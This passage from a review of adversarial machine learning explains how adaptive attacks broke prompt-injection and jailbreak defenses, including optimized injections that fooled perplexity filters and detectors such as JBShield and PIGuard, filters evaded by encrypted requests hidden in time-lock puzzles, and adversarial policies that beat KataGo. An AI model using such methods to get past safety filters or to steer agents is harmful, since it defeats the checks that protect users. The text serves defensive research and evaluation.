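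One of the eight was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Attacks found by gradient search tend to be gibberish, and the filter caught 65% of them. Zhan and colleagues switched to a search that also favors readable text, and the filter caught 1%. They also attacked a trained detector, which caught 61% of plain injections. They used a search that lowered the detector's score while also steering the agent, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors in 2017. Detection fell to 1% on one model and 10% on the other.

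Llama 3 8B followed only 9% of the plain injections without a defense, but the optimized attacks succeeded more than half the time even with defenses in place. The low rate on plain injections was therefore a poor guide to how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

The study has limits, most of which Zhan and colleagues state themselves. They tested each defense alone, did not measure its effect on ordinary use, and assumed an attacker with complete access. Their eight defenses and the later twelve also do not add up to twenty separate broken defenses, because both sets include prompt sandwiching and a detector from Protect AI.

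### Why text is harder to test than images

An image attack succeeds if the model mislabels the image and no pixel has changed by more than a set limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models have no equivalent of either condition. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, but people disagree about what is harmful, and a judge who isn't an expert may be unable to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. There is also no agreed limit on the attacker's input. If any prompt that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, so does asking a model to repeat a harmful paragraph, even though the attacker already has it.

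The second difficulty is searching for an attack that works, because tokens can't change by small amounts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and the slope at one string is a poor guide to the others. When an automated attack fails, the tester therefore can't easily tell whether the defense is strong or the search was bad.

*PISmith* (2026) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the attacker succeeded on the first try 87% of the time and within ten tries every time, averaged over 13 sets of tests. Older search methods had averaged between 11% and 21%, so a developer who tested only with those would have thought the defense fairly strong. *RAISED* (2026) presents a newer defense against prompt injection, which its developers also tested with the PISmith program.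 For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's reward stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers don't count this as evidence of robustness and claim protection only against static attacks.

The third difficulty is that the judge is usually another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. An attack that works on the model being tested can also work on the judge. And if a defense uses a filter similar to the judge, the filter blocks the same replies that the judge would have marked as harmful. The defense then gets a nearly perfect score, even if both miss other harmful replies.

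Attackers that learn from a score run into the same problem. The attack on StruQ aimed to make a model output a particular phrase. The attacking model learned that repeating a string many times raised its score, because language models tend to echo repeated text, a tendency unrelated to StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking because, as Zhan and colleagues note, a program can check whether the agent made the payment or sent the email the attacker asked for. Results still depend on which tasks the tester picks. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing prompt injection defenses, found that a defense that works well on one set of tests often fails on others.

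According to Rando and colleagues, some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors, because a classifier must label every picture correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain behavior and can always refuse. That argument has some force, but a model that refuses too often loses its value, and there is no standard measure of how useful a general-purpose model remains.

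### A broken defense, rebuilt

Some researchers have tried to repair the defenses they broke. JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal values while the model processes a prompt. It flags the prompt only if it finds both a pattern typical of harmful requests and another typical of jailbreaks. Its developers reported that it detected every gradient attack they tried on Llama 3 8B, including some they had modified to evade it.

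Derya and Sunar needed three versions of an attack to break JBShield (*Revisiting JBShield*, 2026). The first only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. The second targeted the detector and reached 50%, but many of the prompts that got past the detector didn't produce harmful answers. The third did both and reached 53.4%. It never hid the jailbreak pattern, because removing the other pattern was enough to prevent the alarm. The attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's internal values to steer it back toward refusing.

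Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal values that is linked to refusing. RTV measures how closely the values line up with this direction at three layers of the model and at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with the numbers for ordinary harmless prompts and for ordinary harmful ones:

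$$M(x)=\min\big(d_+(x),\,d_-(x)\big),\qquad d_\pm(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_\pm)^\top\,\Sigma_\pm^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_\pm)}$$

Here f(x) is the list of 15 numbers for prompt x. The average lists for harmless and harmful prompts are μ₊ and μ₋, while Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the numbers vary together within each group. RTV flags a prompt if M is large, which means the prompt resembles neither group. It doesn't flag an undisguised harmful request, since the model should refuse that anyway.

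With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. At 1%, it caught 81% of them. Derya and Sunar then designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best one succeeded 7% of the time and took an average of 515 search steps, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They argue that RTV is harder to beat because an attack has to push the model's internal values away from the pattern seen in harmless prompts to get an answer, but keep them close to that pattern to avoid detection.

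That is a large improvement, but 7% is only the best result so far. The search stopped at 600 steps, and many attempts used nearly all of them. Derya and Sunar tested one model, and they did not test attacks that directly alter the model's internal representation of the text, which have beaten similar detectors. RTV was also weaker against an older attack called PAIR, in which a language model rewrites a request in fluent prose. It caught 58% of 50 PAIR prompts, whereas JBShield caught 77%. An attacker might therefore do better with ordinary-sounding language than with an attack built specifically for RTV.

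Two other groups published similar work in June 2026. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four other detectors that read a model's internal values. On average, 60% of attacks on Llama 2 and 88% of attacks on Vicuna both escaped detection and got a harmful answer. For the paper's own detector, which follows a prompt through all the model's layers, the figures were 17% and 13%.

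*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompt-injection defenses on a small model. On average, the most successful static attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. The paper's own defense trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and each of six adaptive attacks on it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

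All three replacements have done well against adaptive attacks, but those attacks came from the defenses' own developers. Most of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also done well against their developers' adaptive attacks.

### Were the targets too easy?

Most of the twelve defenses came from research papers. The filters from Google, Meta and Protect AI are exceptions, but they did no better than the others. A company protecting a valuable system would probably combine several methods, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters. They did not test the full set of safeguards that a leading AI company puts around its most dangerous capabilities, so their results don't show how well those safeguards work.

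Size alone doesn't make a company's strongest model safe. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract three embedded secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings. The attacker extracted every secret from all three models, and did so within ten rounds for two of the models. However, leaking a secret from the prompt is less serious than helping with a weapon, and companies may put less effort into preventing it.

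A stronger objection is that the attacker's budget was too large. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. When their search succeeded, it needed much less than that, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries depending on the model and defense. But when the search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see.

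*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with fewer resources and less information. This attacker doesn't know which defense it faces, learns only how often an injection worked, and gets six rounds of revision. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but this attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases, compared with 52.4% without any defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. These figures come from different models and tasks than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported for PIGuard, but they suggest that an attacker's success depends heavily on its resources, and that a defense well-equipped researchers can break may still stop many attacks by others with fewer resources.

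PIGuard's performance also depended on the user's request. It let through 17.3% of attacks on GPT-4o mini when the user had spelled out the task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a text said, for example by doing everything on a to-do list. An injection can look like another item on such a list, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

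Attackers may also need a large budget only once. The PISmith program trained its attacking model on 100 examples from a single set of tests, and the model then worked on twelve sets that weren't used in training. Whoever has the trained model can reuse it or share it, and later attackers need only a few tries.

Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses that set what an agent may do before it reads any untrusted text, or that enforce rules in ordinary software outside the model. Most of the attacks they chose would have failed against these defenses by design, though agents restricted this way can do fewer kinds of tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note that several such systems have reportedly almost eliminated attacks on AgentDojo. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the defenses that track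 where each piece of information came from also largely held up against the adaptive attacker. They limit what the agent can do even after an attack has fooled the model, so they don't need to recognize the attack.

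## Why has attacking been easier than defending?

Researchers have offered several explanations for the attackers' success. Attackers usually move last, and they need only one weakness. Trained networks rely on fragile patterns, filters are often weaker than the models they guard, and many developers test their defenses badly. These explanations can all be true, but they predict different things about other conflicts. An advantage that comes from moving last should shrink wherever a defender can respond, while one that comes from how networks learn should persist in any conflict involving those networks.

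### The order of moves

Researchers publish a defense, and attackers then study it for as long as they like. Game theory has a general result about this. Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defense d. Then

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\, S(a,d)\;\le\;\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\, S(a,d)$$

On the left of the inequality, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply. On the right, the order is reversed. The inequality holds because, for any attack a and defense d, the best defense against a allows at most S(a, d), and the best attack on d achieves at least S(a, d). So neither side does worse by moving second than by moving first.

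Suppose there are two defenses and two attacks, with these success rates for the attacker:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 10% | 90% |
| Defense B | 90% | 10% |

If a defender openly commits to either defense, the attacker will use the attack that defense can't stop, which succeeds 90% of the time. An attack succeeds only 10% of the time if the defender sees it before choosing a defense. A test with a static attack measures this second case, but once a defense is published, attackers will choose their attack in response to it.

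The defender can lower the attacker's success rate below 90% by choosing a defense at random. If the defender uses A with probability q, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) and attack 2 with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best at q = ½, where both succeed 50% of the time. An attacker who also chooses between the attacks with equal odds succeeds 50% of the time against either defense. When both sides randomize this way, neither gains from knowing the other's odds.

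Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that under mild conditions on the loss, the two sides of the inequality also become equal for adversarial examples if the defender can pick a classifier at random. In their example, half the data sit at 0 on a number line and have one label, while the rest sit at −1 and +1 and have the other. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Each of two classifiers classifies only one of the outer points correctly, and the attacker can make either classifier wrong every time. If a coin toss picks the classifier after the attacker has moved, the error rate drops from 100% to 75%, so the defense is still poor.

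Randomness also helps only when the defenses are vulnerable to different attacks. Attacks that worked across most of the random choices broke the 2018 defense that randomly resized images. Randomness protects less when the attacker can try repeatedly. If the defender chooses again at random for each try, and each try has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten tries will succeed 99.9% of the time.

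The experiments on language models don't isolate the effect of moving second. The adaptive attacks on PIGuard did much better than the fixed one, but the adaptive attackers also had hundreds of tries. The attacker who didn't know how MELON works still saw how the system reacted to each attempt, which is another way of moving second. A cleaner test would give an attacker full knowledge of the defense and a single try.

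The order in which attacker and defender move depends on the setting, and it can differ within one system. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a jailbreak as a conversation in which the attacker sees each reply before writing the next prompt. A reply that avoids harm now, such as a refusal with a safer suggestion, can help the attacker later. The attacker moves second within the conversation, but the developer can read the transcript afterward and change the system before the next conversation.

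### One weakness is enough

A defender has to handle every input correctly, while an attacker needs only one that fails. If a system has 1,000 possible weaknesses and the defender has an independent 99.9% chance of closing each one, the chance of closing them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Developers can keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this is enough. Their model has N possible attacks. In every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works. Developers fix whatever the testers find, and no fix ever comes undone. Then

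$$\Pr(\text{some attack still works after } t \text{ rounds})\;\le\; N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

because each attack survives a round with probability at most 1 − ε, and there are N of them. With a million attacks and ε = 1%, the developers can be 99% sure of having fixed everything after 1,833 rounds.

The assumption about ε is hard to meet when there are many working attacks. If testers have a 1% chance of finding each one, they find on average 1% of them in every round. That is 10,000 attacks if there are a million. But there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and even if only a tiny fraction of them work as attacks, no tester could find 1% of that fraction. The approach can still work if each fix stops a whole family of related attacks, because N is then the number of families. So far, training on known prompt injections has given little protection against related ones.

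New attacks also become possible as systems change. When developers let models read longer inputs, attackers began filling prompts with long series of examples that steer the model toward forbidden behavior. Majumdar and Chavan show that developers who fix one attack per round can eventually fix every attack on an endless list, but some will always remain. Further training can also undo fixes by weakening a model's earlier safety training.

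The need to cover every input is only part of the explanation. A login program must reject every wrong password, far more than anyone could test, and it succeeds because one simple rule, comparing the password with the stored one, covers them all. Nobody has a comparable rule for "this picture shows a cat" or "this request is harmful", so developers train a network on examples and hope it behaves well on other inputs.

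The attacker also has to be able to keep searching until it finds a weakness. In most research, an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, so a single weakness is easy to find. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker decide how much to search. An attacker who expects to lose more by searching than it would gain will give up, so a defender can deter attacks without fixing every weakness.

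### Does high dimension make errors unavoidable?

The linear example showed how tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up. Some researchers went further and asked whether every classifier for such data must have adversarial examples.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point on one of two spheres with the same center, of radius 1 and 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Even the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

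In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. A cap around one pole that holds just 1% of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator, and most other points are close to its edge. No other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther away on average. If a model is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

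$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in randomized smoothing. With n = 500, this gives 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.23 at one error in 10 million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

This result assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the model makes some errors. A simpler network, better suited to the task, learned it perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also compared their theory with MNIST's handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from an image. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. The network could have been about five times as robust without being more accurate, so geometry did not limit its robustness.

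Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the theory to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class of images, compared with spreading the class evenly over all possible images. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of all possible images. Then the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that lies within a distance ε of a wrong answer, is at least

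$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the share is at least 99.97%. But real photographs are not spread evenly, because neighboring pixels tend to match. The usual limit in CIFAR-10 tests allows a distance of about 1.74, where the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about two billion. Confining just 31 of an image's 3,072 numbers to half their range would make U that large.

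Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling an image's width this way also doubles the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the extra pixels do not inevitably make classifiers easier to fool. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about as many values per image (3,136), even after adversarial training. The variety of images within a class seems to matter more than the number of pixels.

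*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how strongly this geometry applies to real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere results as a warning rather than a proof about real images.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes a different argument from high dimension. Natural images may lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A classifier can be right on the surface but wrong just beside it, where it had no training examples, and an attacker can move an image off the surface in many directions. This may explain many attacks, but the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found were on the surface itself.

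### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are fragile because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label, and robust when it still does so after the worst permitted change:

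$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that helps it predict, whether or not the feature is robust. An attacker can then reverse the fragile features with a change to the input that people can't see.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled, with dogs marked as trucks and ships marked as cats. A new classifier trained only on this set correctly labeled 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of trucks and cats.

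Some visible clues might have leaked into the random labels. In a second version, all images in a given class received the same wrong label, so visible clues would teach the classifier the wrong answer. The classifier still labeled 43.7% of ordinary images correctly. In a separate experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

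Fragile patterns could also explain why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, even if their designs differ. Of five kinds of network trained on the relabeled images, those that learned best were also the most vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

This explanation is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can have adversarial examples too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone.

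These experiments all involve small changes to images, so they don't directly explain why jailbreaks work, but language models may have a similar weakness. Research suggests that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A refusal that depends on those tokens is a useful but fragile pattern, since it works on ordinary requests but fails when an attacker gets the model past the opening words.

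### Accuracy against robustness

If fragile patterns help a classifier, it should be less accurate without them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task in which the label is either +1 or −1. One strong clue matches the label 95% of the time. Each of many weak clues is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, whose average is slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

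Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 weak clues, each with an average value of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. One weak clue points the right way only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every clue by 0.06 in the opposite direction, the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong clue is about 1 in size, so this shift barely affects it.

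Using both kinds of clue can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary cases but less accurate under attack. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong clue is wrong and the weak clues are right. To be more than 95% accurate, a classifier must trust the weak clues in some of these cases. An attack makes the weak clues wrong, so they also conflict with the strong clue in the 95% of cases where the strong clue is right. The classifier can't tell these cases from the original 5%, and there are 19 times as many of them, so its accuracy under attack can't exceed 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue has 95% accuracy in both conditions.

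The result holds only if no clue is both reliable and robust. If the strong clue were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect on both measures. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfect and robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. People recognize most photographs without being fooled by tiny changes, so image recognition may be closer to that task.

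Evidence from real classifiers is mixed on whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones, with the size of the change shrinking linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. With the methods and data available at any given time, making a classifier more robust still lowers its accuracy somewhat, but better methods and more data improved both on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard between 2018 and 2024. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* summarizes earlier theory, which found that robust classifiers can need much more data and computation than ordinary ones.

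The same conflict can appear without an attacker. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that training for accuracy in one environment rewards shortcuts that fail in another. Fragile patterns and the accuracy models gain from them come from the training data and the training goal, so both would remain even if the attacker had no head start.

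### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues broke were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a much older and smaller language model, and the fourth was proprietary. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can block all harmful prompts.

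The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number n. Starting from 2 with n = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Even if the puzzle takes a billion squarings and n is hundreds of digits long, the maker needs only a short calculation, while everyone else is thought to need all the squarings, one after another.

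The proof starts with a language model that writes harmless prompts. It replaces the model's random choices between tokens with an encrypted request, whose key is the solution to a puzzle. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the encrypted request looks like random numbers, so the resulting prompt looks like any other harmless one. The model that receives the prompt has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't, so a filter that lets ordinary prompts through must let this one through too.

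The theorem shows that such a model can exist. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside, but existing models need not behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the construction is contrived, but argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks. A filter as powerful as the model could also solve the puzzle, but it would need as much computation to run and might itself be untrustworthy.

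Ball and colleagues also prove that even among stronger filters, none that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) can recognize the harmful prompts if the model and the attacker share a secret key. This proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The result also holds without a shared secret if the model has a public encryption key. Filters on the model's output can fail even when they use more computation than the model, but the proof of this defines harm in terms of a hidden message that no efficient filter can find.

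Several findings on computational hardness in late 2026 were closely related to these assumptions but didn't overturn them. As Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis said that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, calls exponential hardness a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which says only that problems such as 3-SAT can't be solved in polynomial time. The theorems on filters don't assume the stronger conjecture. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December, according to *Quanta Magazine*. If they were equal, one-way functions could not exist and most of the results would fail.

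Time-lock puzzles rely on a separate assumption, that some calculations can't be sped up by running many computers in parallel. In *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, Guan and Montgomery found a formal separation between this kind of function and one-way functions, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Anyone who can factor n can use the puzzle maker's shortcut. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that a researcher using Claude had factored an 896-bit number, a new record for its type. But a puzzle maker can choose a larger number, and a filter that has one second to judge a prompt couldn't factor even an 896-bit one.

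Other time-lock puzzles rely on lattice problems. The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November needs a quantum computer, which ordinary filters don't have. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in cryptography and restricted access to the details, so outsiders can't check whether the weaknesses affect the puzzles.

Nasr and colleagues report that many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace instructions, which a filter can't block without also blocking a lot of harmless text. None of the filters in the earlier tests failed because of a cryptographic puzzle, so the theorem is better read as a warning about relying on a weak filter alone. It doesn't cover defenses that limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

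### Poor testing and incentives

Many defenses looked strong because their developers tested them badly. Better testing would have exposed their weaknesses without fixing them.

Poor testing can greatly increase the share of published defenses that later fail. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 10 are sound. A weak test passes all 10 sound ideas and 30 of the other 90, so researchers publish 40 defenses and attackers break 30 of them. If a better test passed the same 10 sound ideas but only 3 of the others, attackers would break 3 of 13.

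Language models are also hard to test, which adds to the problem. Nasr and colleagues compare testing them to ordinary computer security, where the best attacks usually need human ingenuity. Reusing a public list of attacks is much easier than inventing a new attack for each defense. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with almost perfect scores on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

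Incentives probably make this worse, although the evidence is indirect. The developers of a defense are often in the best position to break it because they know it best. But if they succeed, they may have nothing to publish, so they have little reason to keep attacking after the first few attempts fail. Attack researchers have the opposite bias, because a broken defense makes a better paper than a failed attack. The large surveys of image defenses mostly avoided the attack researchers' bias.

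Better testing has made claims about adversarial training on images more reliable, but the best accuracy under attack is still well below ordinary accuracy. So although poor testing can explain why so many claims were wrong, it doesn't explain why careful researchers haven't built a classifier that resists nearly all small changes.

### Research setting or system?

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gives a rough idea of how much attackers gain from seeing a network's weights. It labels about 87% of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 46% against attackers who could see its weights and to 64% against those who couldn't. Access to the weights therefore accounts for about 18 of the 41 points lost. Attackers without access still lowered accuracy by 23 points, and a better black-box attack might have lowered it further.

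Attackers' ability to see a system's details, move last and easily make repeated attempts depends on the research setting, as does the poor testing of defenses. A defender who can hide a system's details, limit attempts or respond after an attack could remove part of the attacker's advantage.

Fragile patterns are a property of the systems themselves, so more secrecy wouldn't remove them. The need to cover every input arises partly because networks lack a simple rule that covers all cases, but it also depends on the attacker being able to search for the exceptions. The limit on filters depends on how much computing power the defender chooses to give the filter compared with the model.

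## Do more capable systems become harder to attack?

Image classifiers and language models make many mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so attacks might stop working as systems improve. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because programs play it far better than any person, and an attacker, like any other player, can only place a stone or pass.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

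Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search that plays out possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

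Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it could not see the weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

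Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Another adversary was trained against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version searching at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

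This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. An attacker who knows one weakness can therefore beat a far better player.

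More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. Its win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and to 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search lets KataGo look further ahead, so it may find the capture. But it uses the same network to judge the positions where the search stops, and a position before the capture can still look safe.

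### Three attempts to fix the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, and trained attackers beat all of them. A fix had seemed within reach because the weakness was known and a person can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

KataGo's developer had made the first change in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with a ring. The original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, using 8% of the computation spent on the defense, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also trained an adversary that uses a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

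For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. They then separately trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096.

The third defense replaced the type of neural network that KataGo and similar programs use, in case that design caused the weakness. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary still beat it with a ring.

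With 65,536 visits per move, the programs still lost 56% of games under the first defense, 42% under the second and 78% under the third. The first two defenses did increase the computation needed for attacks. Wang and colleagues had already found that each gain in the attacker's win rate took more computation against a defended KataGo, and thought much more adversarial training might make attacks computationally impractical.

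During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, but that training didn't protect it against slightly different attacks. A person would see the rings as small variations on one trick. KataGo learned to handle some and still lost to others, so each fix removed much less of the weakness than a person's understanding of the trick would have.

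### Larger language models

Testing whether robustness grows with ability requires many models of different sizes. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They trained most of the models as classifiers for six tasks, such as recognizing spam, judging whether a film review is positive and checking whether two passwords match. A seventh task tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests. The attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the text. For the classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack.

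Without adversarial training, model size had an inconsistent effect. On film reviews, the gradient attack GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of this research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that chance differences in training could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

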